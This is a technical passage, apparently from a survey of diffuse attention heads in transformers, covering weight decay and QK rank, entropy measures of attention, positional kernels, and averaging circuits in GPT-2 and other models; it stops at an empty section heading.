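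If only the query weights or only the key weights are zero, the head's scores can move away from zero after the first training step. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), a study of how to tune a small model and transfer the settings to a large one, recommends starting with zero query weights and random key weights. Under the scaling used there, random initial scores vary more in small heads than in large ones, and zero queries remove that difference. Every head then starts with all its content scores at exactly zero. The key weights get no gradient on the first step, but the query weights do. The scores generally become nonzero after that step, so starting with perfectly uniform attention does not by itself keep a head uniform.

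Unless $G$ is zero, the point where the query and key matrices are both zero is a saddle and not a minimum, because some small changes to both matrices lower the loss. How fast a head leaves this point depends on the singular values of $G$, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. If the largest is $\sigma_1$, tiny query and key weights grow together as $e^{\sigma_1 t}$ under plain gradient descent, where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. Halving $\sigma_1$ therefore doubles the time a head needs to leave.

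### When all tokens look alike

The signal also disappears if all the tokens in a layer have the same vector, because every $x_j-\bar x$ is then zero. Uniform attention writes the same average to every position, which pushes a model toward this state, called rank collapse by theorists.

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, prove that under uniform attention and complete collapse the query and key gradients vanish. They also calculate what happens on the way there. For random token vectors of width $d$ with correlation $\rho$, the derivative of the layer's outputs $S$ with respect to the query weights has an expected squared size of

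$$\mathbb E\left\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_Q}\right\|^2 \;\propto\; \frac{n-1}{n}\,(1-\rho)^2\,d\,(n+d)$$

At a correlation of 0.9, this expression is one hundredth of its value at zero correlation. The same quantity for the value weights rises with $\rho$, so a layer whose tokens are similar can still learn what to write while learning almost nothing about where to attend. The expression sums over $n$ positions, and each position's share levels off once $n$ is well above $d$, so the expression does not fall as $1/n$. This is consistent with the earlier point that long texts mainly weaken the signal from rare helpful tokens.

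In their analysis, residual connections, which carry each token's own vector past the attention layer, only delay the collapse. With enough layers, the correlation still approaches 1 unless each layer's contribution is scaled in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) finds that strong enough residual connections prevent collapse at the start of training. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) finds that dropout, the random deletion of activations during training, also prevents it.

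Noci and colleagues tested the practical effect on German-to-English translation, using plain gradient descent. A multiplier on the attention scores, which controls the size of the query and key gradients, raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) from 32.8 to 35.7. The usual design reached 35.4 with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately. Weak query–key gradients therefore seem to hurt training if nothing compensates for them. But collapse affects all the heads in a layer, so it can't explain why one head stays diffuse while others in the same layer specialise.

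### How weight decay can hold a head at zero

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Under plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength. Such a penalty can't produce exact zeros in a single matrix, because its gradient shrinks with the weights, but it can in a product of two matrices.

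A model can produce the product 4 from two numbers as 2 × 2, with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(4+4)=4\lambda$, or as 4 × 1, with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(16+1)=8.5\lambda$. For any product $ab$, the penalty is smallest when the factors have equal size, and that minimum is $\lambda|ab|$. The penalty therefore pulls the product towards zero with strength $\lambda$, however small the product becomes.

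For matrices, the size of the product becomes its nuclear norm $\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*$, the sum of its singular values:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\lVert W_Q\rVert^2+\lVert W_K\rVert^2\big)\;\ge\;\lambda\,\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*$$

The two sides are equal if the factors are balanced, that is, if $W_QW_Q^\top = W_KW_K^\top$. Kobayashi and colleagues show that the factors are balanced wherever training converges. They also show that weight decay on the two factors gives the loss the same local minima as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, with the product restricted to ranks the head can reach. In the limit of small steps, any imbalance shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, so the penalty starts to act on the product early in training.

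A condition for a head to stay at zero follows. For a small QK matrix $W$, the loss changes by about $\langle G, W\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries. This can't reduce the loss by more than $\sigma_1\lVert W\rVert_*$, while the penalty adds $\lambda\lVert W\rVert_*$:

$$L(W)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_* \;\gtrsim\; L(0) + (\lambda-\sigma_1)\,\lVert W\rVert_*$$

Weight decay lowers the growth rate near zero from $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_1-\lambda$. If $\sigma_1$ is smaller than $\lambda$, every small step away from zero raises the total, so the saddle becomes a local minimum. Decay can therefore hold a head with a weak signal at zero for as long as the rest of the model leaves $G$ small, whereas without decay the head would still grow, only more slowly.

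Kobayashi and colleagues work out a linear case in full. A network multiplies its input by two matrices in turn and learns to match a target with singular values $s$. At a stable equilibrium, each singular value of the product is $s-\lambda$ if $s$ is greater than $\lambda$, and zero otherwise. A network with one matrix instead of two ends with $s/(1+\lambda)$, which is never zero. With $\lambda=0.4$ and the five targets they use in a demonstration, the formulas give:

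| Target $s$ | Product of two matrices | Single matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.71 |

Strictly, this network models the value and output matrices, though the paper describes it as attention over a single token. With one token, the attention weight is always 1, so the scores don't matter. The analysis carries over to the QK matrix through the general result, with the singular values of $G$ in place of $s$.

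### Rank in trained models

To test the theory on transformers, Kobayashi and colleagues measured a pseudo-rank, the smallest fraction of a matrix's singular values that makes up 95 percent of their sum. They trained language models on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and varied weight decay separately for the attention and MLP weights. More decay on the attention weights lowered the pseudo-rank of both the QK and the OV matrices, as it also did in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

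The effect on prediction was small. These are the perplexities (lower is better) for three of their five MLP settings, with standard errors of at most 0.05:

| Decay on MLP weights | Attention decay 0 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 12.01 | 11.98 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.71 | 11.68 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.65 | 11.62 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

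An attention decay of 0.1, the usual choice, performed best in all five settings, beating no decay by 0.05 to 0.11. Some loss of rank was therefore harmless or even useful in these models, and only the strongest decay began to hurt performance.

They also examined the released weights of Llama 2-7B, whose developers used a decay of 0.1. Matching rows of the query and key matrices have nearly equal lengths, and the two sides of the inequality above almost coincide for all heads. Decay had evidently acted long enough to balance the factors. Balance is compatible with a QK matrix of any size, though, so this doesn't show that any head came near zero. (Llama 2 also uses rotary embeddings, so its loss depends on more than the plain product of the two matrices, and the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.)

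Han, Bordt and colleagues found much less loss of rank in a more recent study, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026). They trained versions of OLMo-2-1B on 30 billion tokens with weight decay strengths from 0 to 1. At 0.1, the attention matrices stayed close to full rank. At 1.0, the pseudo-rank of the query–key matrices fell by about half, while the value–output product stayed near full rank.

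One likely reason is that the runs accumulated different amounts of weight decay, which depends on the decay strength, the learning rate and the number of steps. With the published settings and a decay of 0.1, a weight that received no gradient would end at about 0.4 percent of its starting size in the Kobayashi experiment, but at about 73 percent in the OLMo one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the finished OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on far more text, is also nearly full rank. Query–key normalisation in OLMo 2 may also play a part, because it makes the loss depend on more than the query–key product. It evidently doesn't block the effect completely, since a decay of 1.0 still halved the rank.

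Neither study shows heads reaching zero, and pseudo-rank couldn't show it. A matrix is zero only if all its singular values are zero, and pseudo-rank doesn't measure their absolute size. Multiplying a matrix by 0.001 leaves its pseudo-rank unchanged, so a head with tiny but varied QK weights counts as full rank. A QK matrix with a single large singular value has the lowest possible rank, but it can still make the head attend very sharply to one token by matching one feature of the query to one feature of the key.

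### What AdamW changes

The threshold derived above assumes plain gradient descent, but both studies used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size plus a small constant $\epsilon$, so a weak gradient changes a weight almost as much as a strong one.

Kobayashi and colleagues show that AdamW can settle at the stationary points of a penalised loss, but only if training converges and the product of decay strength and weight is well below 1. The penalty's effective strength is then of the order of $\epsilon\lambda$, where $\epsilon$ is AdamW's stability constant and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. With their settings of $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this is about $10^{-9}$, so almost any consistent training signal would pull a head's query–key matrix away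 from zero.

The loss of rank they observed is too large for such a weak penalty to cause. Gradient noise probably accounts for the difference. Each step uses only a small batch of text, so the gradients never settle to zero, and AdamW keeps dividing by the size of their fluctuations. This makes the effective penalty about $\lambda$ times the size of the noise, which is far greater than $\epsilon\lambda$.

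But noise can also keep a QK matrix away from zero. If a head's gradients are pure noise, AdamW turns them into random steps of ordinary size. With a learning rate of $\eta$ and a weight decay of $\lambda$, these steps keep weights at a typical size of about $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$. For a decay of 0.1, that is 0.07 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 0.02 at a learning rate of 0.0001. The second figure is also the starting value in the Pile models. A head with no useful signal may therefore end up with a QK matrix of ordinary size and random content. Decay can shrink the matrix to near zero only if its gradients are also tiny in absolute terms, near AdamW's $\epsilon$ or below, as they might be if the head's OV matrix is close to zero.

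### Measuring the QK matrix

Theory thus leaves open whether trained models contain heads with near-zero QK matrices, and direct head-by-head measurements are hard to find. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports that in GPT-2 small the Frobenius norm of the QK matrices (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is large in the first layer and falls with depth, while that of the OV matrices rises. This trend across layers doesn't identify individual heads whose QK norms are unusually small for their layer.

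Other surveys of weights could miss a head whose QK matrix is near zero. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that the combined norm of the query, key and value weights is almost constant across the layers of pretrained models, but pooling the weights would hide a single small head. The paper suggests that softmax normalises away changes in the size of the scores. Softmax does cancel a constant added to every score, but enlarging the QK matrix multiplies the scores, and softmax does not cancel that. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) examines 5,888 key–value heads in 16 models individually, but it measures the ratio of the longest key in a text to the average one, which stays the same if all the keys shrink together.

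A fair measurement has to use the product. Multiplying $W_Q$ by 10 and dividing $W_K$ by 10 changes both norms but no score. It also has to include the learned gains of the normalisation step before the head, which scale each entry of a token's vector. With these gains on the diagonal of a matrix $\Gamma$, the matrix to measure is

$$\tilde W_{QK} = \Gamma\, W_Q^\top W_K\,\Gamma$$

If every gain were 0.3, the scores would be 9 percent of what the raw weights alone would give. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that preprocessing of this general kind, which simplifies the weights without changing the model's output, substantially alters norm-based similarity measures.

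A norm is easier to interpret as a spread of scores. If the entries of the token vectors were independent and of typical size 1, the standard deviation of the scores would be $\lVert\tilde W_{QK}\rVert/\sqrt d$. In a head of dimension 64, a norm of 0.8 would give a standard deviation of about 0.1. The starting weights of the Pile models have a norm of about 2.4, which gives the 0.3 calculated above. Real token vectors are not spread evenly across directions, so this estimate needs checking against the scores on actual text. Norms also change with depth, so it makes sense to compare a head with others in the same layer, and with itself at the start of training if the developers saved those weights.

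In models that normalise queries and keys, such as those in *IMU-1* (2026), halving $W_Q$ doesn't change the attention scores, so the useful measurements are the learned gain and the angles between queries and keys.

Measuring the OV matrix in the same way helps distinguish possible causes. If the QK matrix is small but the OV matrix is ordinary in size, the head writes an average of the context, transformed by the OV matrix, and later layers may depend on it. If both are small, the head writes little wherever it attends, and the small OV matrix may be why the QK matrix never grew. A small QK matrix does much less to keep the OV matrix small, because the OV matrix still receives a gradient through the average when attention is uniform.

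## How are diffuse heads recognised, and where are they found?

A head can attend evenly without a small QK matrix, so researchers usually look for diffuse heads by measuring the attention weights directly. They run the model on many inputs, reduce each row of a head's attention map to one number, and average the numbers. The result depends heavily on which measure they use and what they average.

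### Four measures of one row

Take the eighth token of a text that starts with BOS. Suppose a head gives BOS 65 percent of this token's attention and each of the other seven tokens 5 percent. Four measures of spread are in common use:

$$H=-\sum_j a_j\log a_j, \qquad H_{\text{norm}}=\frac{H}{\log n}, \qquad a_{\max}=\max_j a_j, \qquad \text{ETC}=\frac{1}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

BOS contributes 0.28 to the entropy and each of the other seven tokens contributes 0.15, for a total of 1.33 nats. The maximum for eight tokens is log 8, or 2.08, so the normalised entropy is 0.64. The largest weight is 0.65. The squared weights add up to 0.44, and the effective token count (ETC) is the reciprocal of that sum, 2.3. A head that attends evenly to $m$ tokens and gives the rest no weight has an ETC of $m$. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses the logarithm of this count, known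 as the Rényi entropy of order 2.

| Measure | Example row | Same row without BOS | Uniform over 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 1.33 | 1.95 | 2.08 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest weight | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.125 |
| Effective token count | 2.3 | 7 | 8 |

Normalised entropy and the ETC can disagree. If one token among 1,000 has 10 percent of the weight and the others share the rest evenly, the normalised entropy is 0.95, but the ETC is only about 92, because it squares the weights and so gives heavy ones more influence. Attention can therefore be far from uniform even when its normalised entropy is high. *$A^2$* (2026) gives an example from the largest DINOv2 model, an image model trained without labels. The combined attention map of the 24 heads in its last layer has a normalised entropy of 0.93, yet a tenth of the image patches receive 46 percent of the attention.

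Intermediate values are also easy to misread. A head that attends evenly to $\sqrt n$ of $n$ tokens has a normalised entropy of 0.5, so a head halfway up the scale can be attending to only 10 tokens out of 100, or about 55 out of 3,000.

### Errors in averaging and normalising

The most serious error is to average attention maps over many inputs before computing entropy, instead of computing the entropy of each row first. Suppose a head always attends to a single word, but the word is in a different place in each of 100 texts. Every row has an entropy of zero, but the average of the 100 maps spreads the weight evenly over 100 positions and has an entropy of 4.6 nats. Because entropy is concave, the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies.

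Averaging over heads has the same effect, which Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) measured in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*. They trained one image model in the standard DINOv2 way and another with extra loss terms that encourage its heads to focus on different regions. When they computed each head's entropy and then averaged the results, the normalised entropy was 0.884 for the standard model and 0.749 for the focused one. When they averaged the heads' attention before computing entropy, the figures were 0.927 and 0.917, so the difference between the models almost disappeared.

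Attention sinks cause the opposite error, because they can hide even attention to the remaining tokens. If a sink has a share $s$ of the weight, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H = \big[-s\log s-(1-s)\log(1-s)\big] + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling them to sum to one. In the example row, the other seven weights are equal, so removing BOS raises the normalised entropy from 0.64 to 1. With 90 percent of the weight on a sink and the rest spread evenly over 999 tokens, the normalised entropy of the full row is only 0.15. But dropping the sink without recording its share would also mislead, because this head's output is mostly the sink's value unless that value is small. A useful survey reports both the sink's share and the spread of the remaining weight.

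Short contexts can make a local head look diffuse. A head that averages the last 50 tokens has a normalised entropy of 1 on a 50-token text and 0.57 on a 1,000-token text, although its ETC is 50 on both. Testing at several lengths also reveals the fading described earlier, where a head with a fixed preference for one token becomes more diffuse as the text grows.

Position also matters in a causal model because the token at position $i$ can attend to only $i$ tokens, so its entropy can't exceed $\log i$. A perfectly uniform head has an average entropy of 3.88 nats over the first 128 positions. Dividing this by $\log 128$ gives 0.80, which wrongly suggests that the head favours some tokens. Each position's entropy should instead be divided by its own maximum, $\log i$, and the first few positions are best left out because they have so few tokens to attend to. Wang and colleagues avoid pooling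 across positions by plotting a separate average for each one.

Raw entropies are also hard to compare between model designs or over time. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) notes that its models have different maximum entropies because some attend to the whole prompt and others only to part of it. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that attention entropy rises during generation in every model it tests. Its values for LLaMA-1B run from about 1.0 to 2.8, so they can't be normalised entropies, which never exceed 1. Raw entropy should rise even if the heads keep behaving in the same way, because every new token raises the maximum.

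### Diffuse heads in language models

Clark and colleagues averaged the attention entropy of each head in BERT-base (2018) over 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, attended very broadly and typically put at most 10 percent of their weight on any single word. Their outputs were roughly a "bag of vectors", a mixture that doesn't preserve word order.

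The 10 percent figure is weak evidence of uniformity, since uniform attention over 128 tokens would give each token 0.8 percent. If no weight exceeds $a_{\max}$, the entropy is at least $-\log a_{\max}$ and the ETC is at least $1/a_{\max}$. A limit of 10 percent therefore guarantees at least 2.3 nats of entropy, less than half the maximum of 4.85. The heads may well have been closer to uniform than this bound requires, but we can't tell from the largest weight alone.

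BERT had broad attention in its last layer as well as its lower layers. In the last layer, attention from the [CLS] token, which BERT places at the start of its input, had an average entropy of 3.89 nats. This is the same as even attention to 49 tokens, and gives a normalised entropy of 0.80 for a full segment. Clark and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information from the whole input there, because its training included a task that used the final [CLS] vector to predict whether two passages belonged together.

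In a model without position encoding that Wang and colleagues trained in 2024, heads in lower layers also generally spread their attention more widely than heads in higher layers, though there were exceptions. The first layer, at least, should be broad because, without position information, two copies of the same word have the same key there, so a head can't prefer the nearer one. It can still select by content, but it can't, for instance, pick out the previous token.

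Models with position encoding can show a similar trend. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) measured the attention entropy of every head in several Pythia models (released in 2023, with up to 12 billion parameters). Later layers had lower entropy on average, but some early heads were also concentrated.

More recently, *Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the normalised entropy of each of the 448 heads in Qwen3-0.6B, a 28-layer model, on 11 tasks, including mathematics, coding and questions about long documents. Only four heads, three in the first layer and one in the second, stayed above 0.5 on every task. None of the four is clearly diffuse in the sense used here. The long documents averaged over 3,000 tokens, and at that length a value of 0.5 corresponds to even attention over fewer than 2 percent of the tokens. The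 paper's attention maps also showed these heads selecting relevant tokens from all over the text.

Another limitation is that the survey measured attention only from the last token of each prompt, which, the paper argues, gathers the preceding context. A head can attend broadly from one kind of token and narrowly from another, so including other positions might change the count.

In Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2-1B, each layer's average attention entropy dropped sharply in the early layers, rose and fell in the middle, and rose again near the end before a final drop. The two Qwen models also had very similar patterns head by head, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the models having the same number of layers and heads. But heads in a layer are interchangeable at the start of training, so the architecture alone does not determine which head number becomes diffuse. Related starting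 weights might explain the match better.

In a smaller, 16-layer model that the researchers trained themselves, every head in the first layer stayed close to a normalised entropy of 1 throughout training. The model was trained on only 20 billion tokens, so its first layer may not have had time to become selective. Heads generally start out diffuse, so a survey of a briefly trained model can't distinguish heads that learned to attend evenly from heads that have not yet learned anything else.

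An entropy penalty during training can also limit the number of diffuse heads. *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs* (2025) applied one to a simplified model of GPT-2's size. Loosening the penalty let more heads reach high entropy, but at a margin of 0.15 only one of the 144 heads (0.7 percent) was in the highest entropy range.

For larger models, the best evidence concerns how much heads vary between inputs. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the heads of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B into "rigid" ones, whose entropy stayed below 0.00001, and "dynamic" ones, whose entropy varied along the text. In Llama, the same head could be rigid on one input and dynamic on another, so a single label for each head would be misleading.

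Their threshold, an entropy below 0.00001, requires a head to put more than 99.999 percent of its weight on one token, but the entropies they measured may be too low. To save computation, their method summarises each stretch of text by the largest and smallest entries of its queries and keys. These extreme vectors tend to be longer than real ones, which makes the resulting attention sharper. An underestimate wouldn't by itself explain why the labels change from one text to another.

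### Diffuse heads in vision models

Broad attention is common in image models. *Scratching Visual Transformer's Back with Uniform Attention* measured attention entropy in three vision transformers in 2022 and found layer averages of up to 4.4 nats, where the maximum possible is about 5.3. That is a normalised entropy of 0.83, equivalent to even attention over 81 of 197 tokens. Adding a module called Context Broadcasting, which gives the model an average of all tokens, made the model's attention less diffuse in every layer. This suggests that some of the broad attention had been supplying a similar average.

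The standard DINOv2 model that Nozawa and colleagues trained has even broader attention by this measure, with an average of 0.884. That average comes from the classification token in the last layer. Because this token helps form a description of the whole image, the figure may not be typical of other layers.

How diffuse the heads become depends partly on the training images. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained small models with 64 heads to classify images divided into 64 patches. They removed the classification token from each row of attention weights, rescaled the other weights and calculated the entropy. They also measured the average distance between each patch and the patches it attended to, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. Entropy doesn't reflect this distance, since attention spread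 evenly over 16 patches has a normalised entropy of 0.67 whether the patches are neighbours or scattered across the image.

On the CIFAR-100 dataset, four of their eight training conditions gave the following results:

| Training images | Accuracy | Normalised entropy of heads | Shortest average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic cropping and flipping | 48.5% | 0.551–0.958 | 0.316 |
| Basic + AutoAugment | 55.2% | 0.763–0.986 | 0.254 |
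| Basic + CutMix | 55.1% | 0.096–0.941 | 0.021 |
| Basic + AutoAugment, CutMix and label smoothing | 63.4% | 0.047–0.975 | 0.008 |

AutoAugment varies the colours and shapes in the images, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and label smoothing makes the target labels less certain. CutMix produced local, concentrated heads, probably because the model had to recognise objects from fragments. With AutoAugment alone, all 64 heads remained broad, but accuracy improved about as much as with CutMix. A model with many diffuse heads is therefore not necessarily poorly trained, though Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained each version only once.

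The trend with depth also differed from that in most language models. With all three additions, attention was most local in the early layers and became broader towards the final layers, whereas with basic training, heads were broad at every depth.

### Separating position from content

Entropy measures how widely a head attends on a given text, but not whether it would attend in the same way on another. The positional-kernel method addresses this by separating the effect of a token's position from the effect of its content. It treats the key at position $i$ as the sum of a fixed position vector $p_i$ and a content vector $e_i$. The score is then a sum of two terms, which the exponential turns into a product:

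$$\kappa_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot p_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot p_j/\sqrt d}}, \qquad c_i=e^{q\cdot e_i/\sqrt d}, \qquad a_i=\frac{\kappa_i c_i}{\sum_j \kappa_j c_j}$$

The weights $\kappa_i$ form the head's positional kernel. In the first layer, they are the attention weights the head would have if every position held the same token. The factors $c_i$ raise or lower each weight according to content.

To estimate the kernel, researchers average a head's keys at each position over about 500 texts. Each average is the position vector plus the average content vector. If the average content is the same at every position, it adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, and the softmax cancels it. The softmax of the query's scores with the averaged keys is then the kernel for that query. In GPT-2 small (2019), the shape of a head's kernel changes little between queries.

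The estimate leaves out the first few positions because many heads in later layers put much of their weight on the start of the text. It is less reliable in those layers because keys there can carry information that depends on both position and content, such as the number of the current sentence. ALiBi and T5 require adding the position terms to the scores before the softmax. With rotary embeddings, the kernel depends on the key as well as the query, though often only weakly.

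GPT-2 small's kernels fall into three broad types. In the first layer, heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 have local kernels (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero). Seven other heads have kernels that decline slowly with distance, including the six whose combined output Gibson analysed. Heads 0.5 and 0.11 have nearly uniform kernels. In the second layer, many heads act almost purely as fixed kernels, so content hardly changes their attention. The third and fourth layers contain many local kernels. GPT-2 Medium follows a similar pattern, and GPT-2 XL does to some extent.

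However, a head can have a uniform kernel without being diffuse. Head 0.5 is a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token. Its attention depends on content, but its kernel is nearly uniform because it attends to copies throughout the text. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 also attend to duplicates, but their kernels favour nearby ones.

Suppose a head has a uniform kernel over 500 tokens, and one token's content raises its score 6 above the rest. That token's factor $c_i$ is about 403 times as large as each of the others, so the token receives 45 percent of the attention. The kernel still has an ETC of 500, but the ETC of the attention weights is about 5.

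Induction heads also combine broad kernels with selective attention. They help a model continue a repeated passage by attending to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. In GPT-2 small, heads 5.0, 5.1 and 5.5 do this, and all three have nearly uniform kernels. The useful token may be anywhere in the text, so a strong preference for certain distances would make it harder to find.

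To establish that a head is diffuse regardless of content, researchers need to show that its kernel is broad and that the factors $c_i$ vary little across kinds of text. The test texts should include repeated words and passages, because these make duplicate-token and induction heads concentrate their attention but barely change the attention of heads that act as fixed kernels.

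## What does a head that averages its context compute?

A head whose attention never changes can still write something different for every text, because it averages the values of whichever tokens are there. In the first layer, an even average summarises how often each token occurs. Let $c_w$ be the number of times that vocabulary entry $w$ appears in the first $i$ positions. If we leave out position vectors and normalisation, every copy of $w$ enters the head as the same vector $e_w$, and the output is

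$$o_i = W_{OV}\,\frac1i\sum_{j\le i}x_j = \sum_w \frac{c_w}{i}\;W_{OV}\,e_w$$

The head's output is linear in the frequencies $c_w/i$, so shuffling the words doesn't change it. The head can't preserve every frequency. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, but each head's value vector has only 64 entries, so a head can pass on at most 64 linear combinations of the frequencies, which its OV matrix determines.

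In later layers, the token vectors also contain information about the surrounding text, so the head averages that too. If one direction of the residual stream marks tokens inside quotation marks, the average along that direction is the fraction of the text that is quoted.

### Many weak cues

Averaging is useful when a text contains many small clues and no decisive one. Suppose a head's value is +1 for British spellings, −1 for American spellings and 0 for everything else. In a certain British text, 2 percent of tokens have British spellings and 0.5 percent have American ones. The value of a random token then has a mean $\mu$ of 0.015 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.16, so a single token reveals almost nothing. Averaging $n$ independent tokens keeps the mean and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt n$:

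$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt n} = \sqrt n\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

The ratio is 0.95 for 100 tokens, 1.9 for 400 and 3.0 for 1,000. At 1,000 tokens, the average has the wrong sign in about one in 1,000 texts.

Real tokens are correlated. A writer who has used "colour" once will probably use it again, and the repeat adds little evidence. If every pair of cues has a correlation of $r$, the noise in their average can't fall below $\sigma\sqrt r$, however long the text. With $r = 0.01$, averaging improves the signal-to-noise ratio at most tenfold.

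An average also leaves out how much evidence there is. A naive Bayes classifier that distinguishes British from American text adds up the log of how much more likely each word is in British text than in American text. An averaging head can output that sum divided by the number of tokens. Two British spellings among 100 tokens therefore give the same output as 20 among 1,000, although the longer text is much stronger evidence. A later layer could undo the division if it had access to the token's position.

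### Six heads in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small (2019) contains a circuit of this kind. Gibson analysed six first-layer heads: 0.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.10. Their positional kernels decline slowly with distance, so they compute an average that somewhat favours recent text.

The softmax makes such heads hard to analyse, because its denominator depends on every token in the text. With the kernel $\kappa_j$ and content factors $c_j$ defined earlier, a head's output is

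$$o = W_O\,\frac{\sum_j \kappa_j c_j v_j}{\sum_j \kappa_j c_j}$$

The numerator is a sum over tokens. If the content factors vary independently, the denominator's variance is $\mathrm{Var}(c)\sum_j\kappa_j^2$, which is $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ divided by the kernel's effective token count. A broad kernel therefore keeps the denominator almost constant within one kind of text. Gibson treated it as a constant, using " the" as the current token. For ordinary prose, the resulting error is at most about 25 percent in the worst heads, 0.6 and 0.8, which emphasise keywords.

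Because the six heads have nearly the same kernel, their effects on a neuron in the following MLP combine into one sum, $\sum_j \kappa_j\,C(w_j)$. $C(w)$ is a fixed number for each vocabulary entry, which Gibson could calculate almost entirely from the model's weights. About 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons had at least one token with a contribution above 5.0. The vast majority of these neurons responded to particular topics, languages or sentiments, including cooking and medieval text.

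Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. British spellings and references raise its input, and American ones lower it. The texts that activate it most strongly are price lists full of "£" signs, which led some automated tools to label it a currency neuron. Neuron 1121 receives about +1 for each token with an opening bracket and −1 for each with a closing one, so its input is a weighted count of unclosed brackets.

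This is good evidence that averages carry usable information in a trained model, because Gibson didn't choose the topics in advance. It doesn't measure how much GPT-2's predictions depend on the circuit, because measuring that requires removing the heads.

### Learning from averages

Uniform attention is also enough for a model to learn which words belong to the same topic. Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, analysed a one-layer model that predicts masked words in artificial documents, each mixing a few topics that share no words. They set the query and key matrices to zero, which makes attention exactly uniform, and trained only the token embeddings. The model has no residual connection, so its predictions depend entirely on the average over the context.

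Let $E_{wu}$ be the inner product of the embeddings of words $w$ and $u$. Li and colleagues prove that at the optimum

$$\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{topic of }w}E_{wu}\;-\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{another topic}}E_{wu} \;=\; \frac{1}{1-(1-p_c)\,p_m}$$

where $p_m$ is the share of words that the training procedure selects for prediction and $p_c$ is the share of those that it leaves unchanged. With BERT's settings of 15 and 10 percent, the right-hand side is 1.16. Words from the same topic therefore have more similar embeddings on average.

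A candidate word's score is the average of its inner products with the document's words. The score rises when the document contains the candidate's topic, even if the candidate itself never appears. The right-hand side is slightly above 1 to compensate for the words that masking removed.

The proof assumes very long documents and topics with no words in common. Its account of training matched what happened when Li and colleagues trained the value, query and key matrices together. For about 400 steps, the value matrix grew while the query and key matrices stayed near zero, as one would expect if even attention gives the value weights a stronger training signal. Then the query and key matrices grew too. In their analysis of this second stage, the optimal attention gives more weight to words from the same topic, so an even average is enough to learn the topics, but training then moves attention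 away from it.

A similar transition occurs in models that learn random sequences. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the previous symbol. These probabilities differ between sequences, so the model has to estimate them from the context.

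Suppose that in a sequence, a 2 is always followed by a 1, while a 1 is followed by either symbol with equal probability. In the long run, two thirds of the symbols are 1s. A model that only counts symbols therefore predicts a 1 with probability 2/3 everywhere, but the correct probability is 1 after a 2 and 1/2 after a 1.

The models learned both solutions in turn. Their attention was even at first, and they soon learned to predict each symbol according to its frequency so far. After a long plateau, they suddenly switched to counting what had followed earlier copies of the current symbol, as an induction head does. Models with one layer never made the switch.

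Learning to predict from overall frequencies may have delayed learning the better solution. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where overall frequencies carry no information, the models learned faster, even when tested on the original chains. An averaging head in a trained model could in principle be left over from an earlier stage when the model relied on those frequencies, so finding one doesn't show that the model still needs its output.

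### Arithmetic with constant attention

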